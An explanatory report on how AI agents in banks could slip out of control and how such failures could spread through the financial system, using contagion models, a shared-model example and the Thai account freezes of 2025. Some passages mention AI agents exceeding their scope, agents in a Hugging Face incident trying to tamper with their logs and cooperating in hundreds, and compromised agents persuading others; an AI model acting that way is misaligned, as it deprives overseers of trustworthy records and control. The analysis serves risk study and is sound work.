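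There seems to be no public report of a bank's own AI agent exceeding its scope and seriously harming customers. That is only mildly reassuring, because such an incident could easily stay private. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government was still looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

A bank could also be harmed by an agent that somebody else has failed to control, as Hugging Face was. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, warned the G20 countries in a letter that the most advanced models show increasingly sophisticated autonomy and an ability to threaten other systems, while many countries lack protocols for releasing them (Dagens PS, 2026). His warning covered cyber risk in general, including criminals who use AI as a tool.

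### Action faster than review

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, switched on faulty software. In about 45 minutes the software made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill just 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million, according to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. They could change the system, but they didn't know what was wrong with it and had very little time to find out.

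Knight's software contained no AI. With an AI agent, staff would also struggle to work out why it was acting as it was. Suppose an agent starts wrongly freezing 20 accounts a second, and the bank reviews a sample of its work once an hour. The agent could freeze 72,000 accounts before anyone looked. A check every five minutes would cut that to 6,000, but it wouldn't help much if staff then took two hours to recognise the pattern, find someone with the power to act and decide what to do.

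The bank could instead limit the agent to 100 freezes an hour. This would work well if the agent malfunctioned. But if criminals attacked 10,000 accounts in one morning, the agent would reach its limit almost at once and leave most of the victims unprotected. The bank has to choose the limit before it knows whether it will face a malfunction or an attack.

### Systems that each obey their limits

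In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to set their prices for the same book. According to the biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed the result, one program set its price just below the competitor's and the other about 27% above. Each round of changes raised both prices by roughly 27%. At that rate a $50 book would pass $23 million after about 55 rounds. The real book's price did eventually pass $23 million, and neither seller could sell it. Chin and colleagues use the case to show how two systems that work as designed can defeat the purpose of both.

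The same thing can happen inside a bank. Suppose the fraud system places a temporary hold on a customer's account, and the customer's loan payment fails as a result. The credit system treats the missed payment as a sign of financial trouble and cancels the overdraft, so more payments fail. The fraud system treats the run of failed payments as suspicious and extends the hold. Both systems have stayed within their limits, and testing either one alone would probably find no fault. The fraud and credit teams can each correct their own system, but the bank may have nobody whose job is to watch the two together.

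In markets, the systems often belong to different firms, so no single firm could stop them all even if it understood the problem. Chin and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms running on conventional software entered a rapid feedback loop, and American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

### A service that stops when the system does

A bank may be unable to switch off the software that screens its payments, even if the off switch works, because it would then have to either let every payment through or block them all.

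Suppose the bank handles 2 million payments a day, and a fault makes its screening AI wrongly refuse 3% of them, or 60,000. If the bank switches off the screening and lets everything through, those 60,000 payments succeed. But so do the fraudulent ones the AI would have stopped, and more fraudsters will try once they realise nobody is checking. The bank may also break the law by sending money to people under sanctions. If it lets nothing through, all 2 million payments fail, more than 30 times as many as the fault was blocking. The managers know what is wrong and could switch the system off at once, but they may reasonably conclude that leaving it on does less harm.

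Chin and colleagues describe a related danger, in which people who feel they are losing control overreact and make a manageable disruption unmanageable. For example, a frightened manager might halt all 2 million payments.

The bank has better options if it prepared them. It could go back to an older set of fixed rules, let through only small payments to familiar recipients, and have staff check the largest payments. But it needs rules that still work and staff who still know the job, and a bank that has relied on AI for years may have neither. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, faced a partly similar problem. It reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. Chin and colleagues recount that it later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna had time to hire, but a bank in the middle of a payments failure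 would have to manage with its existing staff.

The dilemma is usually milder in trading. An investment firm can cancel its orders and stop trading, although it still owns whatever its software bought and may lose money on it. A clearing house faces a dilemma closer to the bank's, because brokers cannot easily switch to another clearing house for an afternoon.

No bank is publicly known to have kept a faulty AI running because the bank couldn't do without it. The argument that banks could lose control this way is based on how payment systems work, and it is weaker if many banks still have a usable alternative.

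### Are bank systems too narrow to escape control?

Little of this has involved AI in finance. Wells Fargo chose a bad target, Knight's software acted faster than its operators could stop it, and the Flash Crash involved harmful interaction, but people or conventional programs were responsible each time. AI agents have exceeded their scope in other fields, and nobody has documented the shutdown dilemma at a bank.

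The sceptic could add that banks deliberately build their systems to be narrow, permissioned and logged. A fraud model only produces a score. Each program can perform only the actions its permissions allow. Logs record what every program did, so staff can trace a mistake and switch off whatever caused it. On this view, a bank's software can fail badly, but people cannot lose control of it in the strong sense, where an AI keeps operating despite everything they do to stop it.

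The sceptic is probably right about fraud models and the other narrow systems that hold most of the authority today. The argument is less convincing for AI agents, which are useful because they can do many things. Permissions protect a bank only if it sets them correctly, as the Amazon outage shows. Logs help only if somebody reads them in time and can trust them. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to tamper with their logs.

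But the scenario requires only a loss of control that lasts long enough to do serious harm, which in finance may be a matter of hours. If a business can't make a margin payment due at noon, it helps little that its bank regains control at three. Knight's software was narrow, yet it nearly destroyed the firm in less than an hour. Apollo Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, covers such cases by dividing loss of control into three degrees (deviation, bounded and strict), based on how much harm people suffer and how hard it is to interrupt.

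This reply makes the second claim much easier to accept, but it lets "losing control" cover failures of very different severity. One bank will probably lose control of its system for an afternoon at some point, and this would usually do little harm to the economy. If nobody could regain control for weeks, the damage could be enormous, but there is little evidence that a bank's systems could get into that state. Anyone estimating the chance of the whole scenario has to use one meaning throughout, and not combine the high probability of a short failure with the damage from a long one.

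## How does one failure spread through the financial system?

A bank that loses control of its software for an afternoon harms its own customers first. The scenario's fourth claim is that the harm then reaches other institutions. It can spread through unpaid debts, forced sales and lost confidence, as financial failures did long before AI. But many firms may also depend on the same supplier or AI model, and its failure would disrupt all of them at once without having to spread from one to another.

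Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk in finance to five weaknesses: liquidity mismatches (having to pay before money comes in), common exposures, links between firms, services that have no substitute, and leverage (owning assets with borrowed money). They argue that AI can make these weaknesses worse, though none of them comes from AI.

### Unpaid debts

Banks often plan to pay today's debts with money that others owe them today. If that money doesn't arrive, a bank may fall short, and then its creditors may fall short too. Working out who can pay what is hard when debts run in a circle. If A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, what A can pay depends on what C pays, which depends on what B pays, which depends on what A pays.

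Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, gave what has become the standard solution. It rests on three rules. A firm never pays more than it has. Its owners keep nothing until its creditors have received everything they are due. If it can't pay all its creditors in full, each gets the same fraction of what it is owed. Together these rules give the clearing condition:

pᵢ = min( Lᵢ , cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ )

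Here pᵢ is what firm i actually pays, Lᵢ is the total it owes, cᵢ is the money it has from outside the group, and aⱼᵢ is the fraction of firm j's debts that it owes to i. In words, each firm pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is less. Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments satisfies this rule for every firm at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one. One can find these payments by first assuming that everyone pays in full, then reducing the payments of firms that can't, checking their creditors again, and repeating until no more firms fall short.

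Suppose A owes B 100, and B owes C 90. A has 100 in cash and B has 5. On a normal day A pays its 100, which gives B 105. B pays C 90 and has 15 left.

Now suppose a fault in A's payment software lets only 40 out. B then has 45 in total, so it pays C 45 instead of 90. B's cushion of 15 absorbed part of the 60 shortfall, and the other 45 passed on to C. A has lost nothing and is still solvent, because it has the remaining 60 and can pay its debts once someone fixes the software. B is solvent too, because A still owes it that 60.

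A loan of 45 to B stops the chain, because B then has 90 and can pay C in full and on time. When A's software works again, A pays the missing 60. B repays the 45 and keeps 15, as it would have on a normal day (ignoring interest).

The loan works only because A's money is stuck rather than gone. If A's software had sent the 60 to strangers who had already spent it, B could never repay the lender, and the loan would only move the loss of 45 from C to the lender. A lender therefore needs to know whether the money is stuck or gone, but in the first hours of an AI fault even A may not know.

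### When more links help and when they hurt

A bank with many creditors spreads its losses widely. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that dense links between banks make the system safer when a shock is small, because they help absorb it, but more fragile when the shock is large, because they transmit it.

Suppose one of ten banks fails to pay the 45 it owes the others, and each of the other nine has 10 in capital to absorb losses. If the banks form a chain, in which each owes money only to the next, the first creditor absorbs 10 and passes on a loss of 35. The next passes on 25, then 15, then 5, which the fifth can absorb, so four of the nine fail. If the first bank instead owes the same amount to all nine, each loses 5 and none of them fails.

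Past a certain size of shock, sharing a loss makes more banks fail. If the shortfall rises to 180, twice the nine cushions combined, each bank in the densely linked network loses 20, and all nine fail. All nine also fail in the chain. But if the ten banks form two separate groups of five, only the four others in the first bank's group fail, and the second group loses nothing.

Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, are much less worried about debts between banks. They estimate how much these debts add to losses by comparing a system of linked banks with an imaginary one in which each bank has the same net worth but no links, and exposing both to the same random losses. The extra losses are typically quite modest.

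One of their numerical examples helps explain this. A bank in the middle of the network has assets of 150. It owes 100 to households and businesses and 10 to each of four smaller banks, which have a net worth of 5 each. If it loses 80, it has 70 left to pay debts of 140, so each creditor gets half of what it is owed. Each smaller bank receives 5 instead of 10, which is just enough for it to survive. The middle bank's owners lose 10, its household and business creditors lose 50, and the four smaller banks lose only 20 between them.

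Glasserman and Young find that contagion is most dangerous when it starts at a large bank that has borrowed heavily and owes a large share of its debts to other financial institutions. They call contagion from one bank to a group of others "weak" if it is no more likely to make the group fail than separate losses at those banks are. A loss at one bank has to be very large to ruin several others, and such losses are rare.

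Both results can be true because they concern different questions. Acemoglu and his co-authors study what happens once a shock of a given size has hit, whereas Glasserman and Young also consider how likely such a shock is. In the main model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, banks are identical and pay outside creditors before other banks, which pushes more of any loss onto the banks. Glasserman and Young allow banks of very different sizes and rank all creditors equally, so outside creditors bear much of the loss. Both take the debts as given and leave out the possibility that banks react to bad news by refusing to lend.

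Glasserman and Young's result is only partly reassuring about AI. The losses in their model are falls in the value of assets such as mortgages, where a total loss is very unlikely. A software fault could easily stop all of a bank's outgoing payments while leaving its assets untouched, and there is little reason to think a complete stoppage is much rarer than a partial one. However, a stoppage may last only hours, and a loan can cover the missing payments. Their measure of contagion also counts only harm to other financial firms, so it excludes the 50 that households and businesses lose in the example, which is still damage to the real economy.

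### Forced sales

B could sell bonds to raise the 45 instead of borrowing it. That may solve B's problem, but it can create one for firms that have never dealt with A, B or C. The sale can set off a fire sale, in which forced selling pushes prices down and so forces others to sell.

Leverage makes this much worse. Suppose a fund owns bonds worth 100, which it bought with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money. Its lender lets it hold bonds worth at most ten times its own money. If bond prices fall by 2%, the bonds are worth 98 but the fund still owes 90, so it has only 8 of its own. It can now hold bonds worth at most 80, so it has to sell 18, or about 18% of its bonds, to repay part of the loan. If enough funds do this at once, the price falls again and they all have to sell more.

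In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply. Pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to those bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. No AI fault was involved, and the funds were mostly following sensible rules about risk.

An AI could start a fire sale by mistake. For example, an agent in a bank's treasury department might wrongly forecast that the bank needs £20 billion by the evening and sell bonds to raise it. The sale would probably do little damage if the market were calm and the bank could stop the agent early. It would be far more dangerous if many borrowers held the same bonds. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that faster transactions and reactions can make a fire sale harder to stop, because a second round of selling may begin before anyone has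 understood the first.

Glasserman and Young think contagion needs extra channels, such as forced sales, to cause large losses in a crisis. They caution that their result on debts does not make all contagion unimportant.

### Lost confidence

A bank can also damage others without missing a payment. Suppose bank D owns £10 billion of bank A's bonds, records them at their market price, and has a cushion of £1 billion. Investors hear that A has software problems, and the bonds lose 6% of their value. D loses £600 million, more than half its cushion, even though A has paid everything on time. Investors may then start to doubt D, causing D's own bonds to fall in value.

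Glasserman and Young think this channel is probably much more important than a simple chain of unpaid debts. They cite the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. It estimated that, in the 2007–2009 crisis, about two-thirds of the losses attributed to the risk that trading partners wouldn't pay came from falls in market value, and only about a third came from actual defaults.

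D still holds A's bonds and hasn't asked for its money back, so this differs from a bank run. But lenders who are unsure which banks are sound may also stop making new loans. B would then struggle to borrow its 45, even though lending to B would be safe.

An AI failure at one bank could make investors worry about other banks, because they may use the same model. If a bank's model starts freezing honest customers' accounts, investors will want to know which other banks use it, whereas a theft by a branch manager gives customers elsewhere little to fear. Cecchetti and colleagues raise a related worry, that people may run when they discover flaws in an AI system or see it behave unexpectedly, because they can't easily understand how it makes decisions. Even a bank that uses a different model might suffer, unless it could quickly show that its model doesn't have the same flaw.

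### One supplier behind many firms

All of these channels start with trouble at one institution. The risk from AI differs most from the classic models of contagion in that a shared fault can hit many healthy institutions at the same time.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish two ways that many organisations can fail together. They may all use the same model, so that one flaw affects all of them. Or they may use different models that fail in similar ways, for instance because developers trained them on similar data. A bank that switches models may therefore remain more exposed to shared failures than it expects.

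The dependence can also be hard to see. Suppose one bank buys its fraud software from supplier X, a second buys from supplier Y, and a third builds its own. X and Y may both have built their products on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that other products can use, and the third bank may rent its computers from the same cloud company as X. All three may also check customers against the same commercial database. A bank can usually identify its own suppliers, but it may have to ask several companies to learn what those suppliers depend on.

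The shared supplier may even be outside finance. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that an AI failure in a power grid or telecoms network could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms, and so quickly become a financial crisis.

Conventional software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some at banks. The fault hit these banks because they had installed the same product, not because of debts between them or panic selling. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

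Many officials now worry about such dependence. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. According to Știrile ProTV's *Nouă din zece bănci europene folosesc deja IA*, Lagarde said in a June speech that when banks turn to the same language models, the diversity that used to protect the system begins to disappear. However, there seem to be no public figures on how many banks rely on the same model to make decisions about accounts or trades. If most use it only to summarise documents, losing it would be only a minor disruption.

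### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks each use a separate AI model to screen payments, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. Now suppose all ten banks use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If that model fails, all ten banks lose their payment screening at once.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
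|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks hit per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is hit | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more are hit | 0.011% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are hit | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

Each bank's own risk and the average number of failures are the same in both cases, and years with any failure are rarer with the shared model. But suppose customers and other banks can cope with two failures in a year and not with three. Failures would exceed that limit about once in 100 years with the shared model, compared with about once in 8,800 years with separate models.

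The comparison may well overstate how often a shared model would fail, because a large supplier can afford better testing than ten banks working alone. But the shared model would have to be nearly 90 times as reliable as each separate model to make a failure at three or more banks as unlikely as it was with separate models. The comparison also assumes that separate models fail independently and that a shared model fails at every bank at once. In practice, separate models may share data or a cloud company, and a shared model may fail at only one bank because that bank set it up badly, so real systems lie somewhere between the two columns.

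A shared fault also makes the older channels more dangerous. In the example of A, B and C, a loan of 45 to B stopped the chain. If the banks that would normally lend to B use the same failed model, they may be unable to send the money, and the central bank becomes the most likely source of help. Banks that all need cash on the same afternoon may also sell the same bonds.

Glasserman and Young's result offers little reassurance in this case. Their limits on contagion still hold when many banks suffer losses together, but they apply only to the losses that links between banks add to the direct losses. If a fault has already hit all ten banks directly, the links can add almost no further loss, and the total damage would be enormous even though contagion was small.

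### A theory of many agents on one model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops this case mathematically. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

Nagaraj and Lee begin with a single agent and adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the fraction of the loan it would lose, and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action, its severity, and how much the agent can reach, which they call the blast radius. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a fault that would cost £200 per account, and it can reach 50,000 accounts, the expected harm is £10,000. Halving the number of accounts it can reach halves the expected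 harm, even if nobody improves the model.

They then consider a whole population of agents built on one foundation model. Their main result is that adding more agents or firms never brings the shared part of the risk, measured by expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), below a certain floor. If ten banks each use an independent model with a 1% yearly chance of failing, an average of about 1.4 models fail in the worst 1% of years, affecting 14% of the banks. With 100 banks, the average is about 4.4 failures, so diversification cuts the share to 4.4%. But if all the banks use one model with the same 1% chance of failing, every bank is hit in the worst 1% of years, whether there are ten banks or 100.

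Partial sharing also leaves a minimum chance of a failure at every bank. Suppose half of each bank's 1% annual risk comes from a shared model and half from its own systems. The chance of a failure at all ten banks is still about 0.5% a year, far closer to the 1% if the risk were fully shared than to the near-zero chance if the banks' risks were independent.

Faults may also spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee describe a threshold, as in an epidemic, below which an outbreak dies out and above which it can reach much of the network. Dividing the network into separate parts helps, as does making the agents different enough that an attack on one doesn't work on the others. But agents that defer to one another can develop a common fault without any outside shock, particularly if they defer more under stress. A compromised agent might also persuade others to act, and separating their technical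 systems wouldn't be enough to prevent that. Such persuasion seems more plausible after the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated.

In the paper's model, deliberate attacks make the problem worse. A widely used AI model is an attractive target because the attacker's gain may grow with the number of firms that use it, while the cost of the attack stays the same. Each firm also tends to spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to other firms.

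Nagaraj and Lee's boldest conclusion is that monitoring and later correction cannot remove the shared risk of irreversible harm, so the only remedy is to prevent it in advance, for example by limiting dependence on any one foundation model. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. One is that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which is close to assuming that review cannot help. The assumption is plausible for an instant transfer, but much less plausible for a large payment that a bank can hold for an hour before sending it.

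The result about diversification is stronger because it depends on little more than a fault that all the agents share. It does not show how likely such a fault is. The monograph's numbers are only illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting the model to real data the central open problem.

### The cut-off of June 2026

One real shared failure had an unexpected cause: a US government order. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans. It asked Amazon's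 cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any export of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described it as unprecedented. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards and disputed that the problem was serious. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the order. Customers therefore had no official text from which to judge how long the suspension might last.

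The directive lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Lagarde said in her October speech that Europe regained access to the general-purpose model after some weeks, but that the model with weaker cyber safeguards remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted, as Bentzien (2026) reported in *EZB/Lagarde*.

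Lagarde also said the episode caused no discernible disruption to the financial system. She asked her audience to imagine a future in which almost every institution depends on a few models to adjust trading strategies or find weaknesses in its own systems. Losing access to those models could then be a massive threat to financial stability.

The lack of disruption is mildly reassuring, but this was an easy test. The order arrived late on a Friday night in Europe, when stock markets were closed, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The company had published its safety report on the two models only three days earlier, so few banks can have built important processes on them. Most banks also still give such models little authority over money, so they could do without these two for a few weeks.

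The episode is better evidence about how a shared failure can begin. A government decision about one company removed a product from customers around the world within hours, without giving them a say, although no bank had made a mistake and the models had not broken down. However thoroughly a bank tests its own software, it needs a second model to protect itself from this. It has to try that model out beforehand, because thresholds and instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

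Lagarde proposes that Europe develop its own AI, so that its access can't be cut off from abroad. That would protect European banks from a foreign government's decision, but it would do much less to reduce concentration, because if they all moved to the same European model, they would still share its faults.

A shared model that keeps running but makes mistakes is also harder to deal with than a cut-off, which everybody notices at once. Suppose an update makes the model at all ten banks treat wages from foreign employers as suspicious. Each bank sees a small rise in frozen accounts and might ask other banks whether they see one too. They do, so each bank may conclude that fraud has gone up and leave the accounts frozen.

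## What would happen if an AI blocked accounts on a large scale?

Banks freeze honest customers' accounts through the same process that stops criminals. A faulty AI could therefore do great harm by getting this routine decision wrong many thousands of times.

### From a score to a frozen account

Suppose a woman who sells second-hand phones online receives £900 from a stranger. Her bank's model compares the payment with her usual income and scores her account 87 out of 100 for the risk that it is a mule account, one that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. The bank acts on any score above 80. If the bank allows its software to freeze accounts, the software freezes hers at once. Otherwise an analyst looks at the score and decides whether to freeze it.

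The threshold affects which mistakes the bank makes. With a threshold of 90, the seller would keep her account, but so would a criminal who scored 85.

A freeze can also begin with a report from a victim, the police or another bank. Vixio's *Thailand Launches Multi-Agency Crackdown On Mule Accounts* describes how Thailand sorts suspects by colour. "Black" mules are people the authorities have listed as offenders. "Grey" mules are people reported to the police or a bank, and a shared fraud registry shows their names to every bank. Neither group can open new accounts or receive transfers. "Brown" mules are people whose own bank has noticed unusual behaviour. The registry prevents a criminal from moving to another bank, but it can spread one bank's mistake to all the others.

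The bank may then trace the money to other accounts. If the seller has already sent £600 of the £900 to a wholesaler, her bank can ask the wholesaler's bank to hold that £600. Each further transfer makes it more likely that the account holder knew nothing about the crime. But if a bank waits until it is certain, the money will usually be gone. The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025) reports a speech in which the governor of the central bank said that victims in Thailand take more than 18 hours on average to notice a scam, while the criminals need three minutes to move the money. The Bank of Thailand is therefore connecting the registry to other systems to automate and speed up freezes.

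The seller may learn about the freeze from a text message, or when her card doesn't work at a supermarket. If the bank suspects money laundering, the law may forbid it to tell her why. She can appeal and send an invoice for the phone, which a member of staff then has to compare with the payment. The appeal might take 20 minutes of staff time, whereas the software froze her account in less than a second.

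### Why most flags would be wrong

In a hypothetical country, criminals control 50,000 of the 50 million accounts. A detector catches 90% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Even so, only about 8% of the accounts it flags are criminal.

This happens because there are 999 honest accounts for every criminal one. The detector wrongly flags about ten of those 999, and it catches the one criminal nine times in ten. The table also shows what happens if a fault raises the error rate to 5%, and if the banks also freeze five payees of every flagged account.

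| | 1% of honest accounts flagged | 5% of honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal accounts flagged | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 499,500 | 2,497,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Accounts frozen, including five payees each | 3.3 million | 15.3 million |
| Share of all accounts frozen | 6.5% | 31% |

The detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of honest accounts for half of its flags to be right. A sensible bank would therefore raise the detector's threshold or have analysts check its flags before freezing accounts. The danger is that an AI agent with wide authority skips the analysts' check, or that a model update suddenly raises the detector's error rate.

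Without tracing, a 1% error rate would be terrible for half a million people, but the other 99% of customers could still pay for things, and the economy would probably cope for a few days. With tracing, however, every mistake is multiplied by six in this example.

The last two rows of the table are upper limits because they assume that no two flagged accounts share a payee. Many people pay the same shops and landlords, so fewer accounts would be frozen than the table shows, but they would include many that other people depend on. If banks traced every payment from the flagged accounts in the 1% case, someone who receives money from three people would have about a 3% chance of having their account frozen, while a shop with 200 customers would have an 89% chance. Banks would probably exempt a supermarket chain by name, but they are less likely to have a list of market stalls to exempt.

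Appeals would also take too long. If all 499,500 honest customers appealed and each case took 20 minutes, 1,000 staff would need about 21 working days. A second AI could handle the appeals faster, but if it used the same model as the first, it might well repeat the first AI's mistakes.

### Thailand, September 2025

Thailand had good reasons to freeze accounts quickly. Online fraud cost its people nearly 98 billion baht (about $3 billion) in one year, according to the governor's speech. A 2025 decree requires banks to suspend transactions that may be linked to mule accounts (Kaohoon International, 2025).

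In September 2025 the police and banks extended their search to accounts that had received money from mule accounts. According to a police commander in The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), criminals were increasingly using stolen money to buy goods from unsuspecting online sellers and reselling them for cash, so the stolen money ended up in honest sellers' accounts. He added that banks automatically freeze accounts that suddenly receive large sums from unusual sources, so someone who sells electrical appliances could have their account frozen.

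Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, complaints spread on social media. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) describes long queues at cash machines because people feared their accounts would be blocked next. A satay seller in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken rice shop in Chanthaburi put up signs refusing transfers. Market traders in Surin were worried too, but they kept accepting QR code payments because most of their customers no longer carried cash.

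Reports of the number of frozen accounts differed widely. *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers’ Accounts* (Tomas, 2025) put the number at more than three million. According to *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (The Nation, 2025), officials said that banks had suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September and that this was not a significant increase.

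The three million is probably a running total of suspected mule accounts that was mistaken for the number of sellers caught in September. The authorities had closed 1.75 million mule accounts by December 2024, according to Bangkok Post's *BOT clamps down on mule accounts*. These belonged to 134,000 people, or about 13 accounts each. On 19 September 2025 the governor put the total at more than 2.8 million. By the end of March 2026 the total had reached 3.56 million, according to Thairath's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026). But the official figure of 10,000 covers only five days, and nobody seems to have published a count of the innocent people affected.

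Officials also insisted that banks were holding only the suspect money, for at most seven days, and that customers could use the rest of their accounts normally. But Thai PBS World reported complaints from small retailers that they could not make transactions or reach their own money, and that they had received little or no warning.

Both versions could be true. Suppose a trader receives 20,000 baht from a criminal, spends most of it on stock and has 5,000 baht left. A hold on the "suspect sum" of 20,000 freezes all she has left and makes her balance show as minus 15,000. The central bank acknowledged that some police orders had in fact exceeded the balance in the account, and that the banks' systems had then shown negative figures. Separately, a technical error stopped some banks from updating their customers' balances on 1 September. They corrected it the next day, but customers who saw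 a wrong balance could easily have mistaken it for a freeze.

Officials reviewed more than 100 cases on 14 September and released only 11 of the accounts. This is weak evidence that about nine in ten suspensions were justified, compared with 8% in the example above. Officials said that most of the other accounts had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail, but an honest shop that has sold a phone to a criminal also has such a link. A central bank official later said that "verification limitations" had prevented more immediate releases, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025).

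The authorities responded quickly, telling banks on 15 September to release innocent customers' accounts within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Reviewers would deal with appeals in three rounds a day and give priority to merchants and to accounts with small balances. Banks also had to notify customers by text message or in their banking app on the night of the suspension.

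The episode also affected how people whose accounts were not frozen used money. In January 2026 the opposition People's Party said that people had withdrawn a record 127 billion baht (about $3.8 billion) in cash in September, and suggested that politicians might be preparing to buy votes. The Nation's *BOT rebuts People’s Party, says THB160 billion cash spike not vote-buying* (2026) reported the Bank of Thailand's reply that people had withdrawn cash because they feared the freezes, and that payments had returned to normal from October. This explanation fits the queues at cash machines in mid-September, although the bank offered no survey of people's reasons. The sum was large for cash but less than the 144 billion baht that PromptPay, Thailand's instant payment system, handles in a day.

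These freezes are only a partial precedent for the loss-of-control scenario. They followed official policy, and people were in charge throughout and largely fixed the problem within weeks. There is no public sign that AI caused it. Officials knew the rule, which was to hold money that had come from a mule account, so they could change it over a weekend. If a learned model had flagged the accounts, they would first have had to work out why.

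In one way, though, the Thai case makes the scenario more worrying. Shops in several provinces stopped taking transfers even though there were only 10,000 suspensions, roughly one for every 6,600 people in the country. An AI that wrongly froze half a million accounts would give people much more reason to be afraid.

The crackdown continued. Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) covers October 2025 to June 2026, when closures averaged about 9,000 a week. That is close to September's weekly number of suspensions, although closing a mule account is different from holding a suspect payment. The comparison suggests that the panic depended less on how many accounts the banks froze than on whose they were and how hard they were to unfreeze. Under a September 2026 agreement, described in The Thaiger's *Bank of Thailand and lenders tighten customer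 checks against illicit money*, Thai financial firms must now consider how preventive measures affect legitimate customers.

### A large bank that receives payments but cannot send them

An AI could also block all of a bank's payments, for instance if its screening software refused every outgoing transfer. Other banks would then not receive money they were counting on. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have estimated how far the shortage would spread.

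*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) is a "pre-mortem", a study of a disaster before it happens. The disaster it examines is a cyberattack, but other banks would be short of the same money if an AI had stopped the payments. The study uses records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which works much like Britain's CHAPS. A bank that cannot operate its own systems can still receive money through Fedwire, because the sender's instruction is enough to complete the payment. The bank therefore keeps taking in other banks' money while paying nothing out.

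The researchers took the actual payments for each day of 2018 and removed everything that one of the five most active banks had sent. They assumed that all other banks still made their payments as usual. They then calculated how much money each bank would have had left in its Federal Reserve account that evening, and repeated this for each of the five.

In the study, a bank counted as "impaired" if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days. The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies. For example, a bank that averages $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would count as impaired below $8 billion.

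On average, only 6% of the other banks became impaired, but they held 38% of all bank assets outside the stricken bank. The percentages differ because the largest banks send much of their money to one another. In the journal version of the study, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the average at 31% of the network.

The measure identifies banks with unusually little money, on the assumption that banks normally keep about as much as they want, so neither figure means that a third of the banking system would fail. The impaired bank in the example still has nearly $8 billion and may be able to pay everyone. The estimate also covers only one day. If the stoppage continued, the average shortfall across the system would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

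Other banks might make things worse by holding on to their money. Eisenbach and his co-authors found that this raised the number of impaired banks only slightly, but that the payments banks withheld could exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the US economy, or about $140 billion in 2018. Banks send each other far more money than the economy produces, so this would have been roughly 5% of what Fedwire handled on an average day. Some of the missing payments would still matter a lot to the people waiting for them, and the researchers point out that an attacker could do more damage by striking on a payday.

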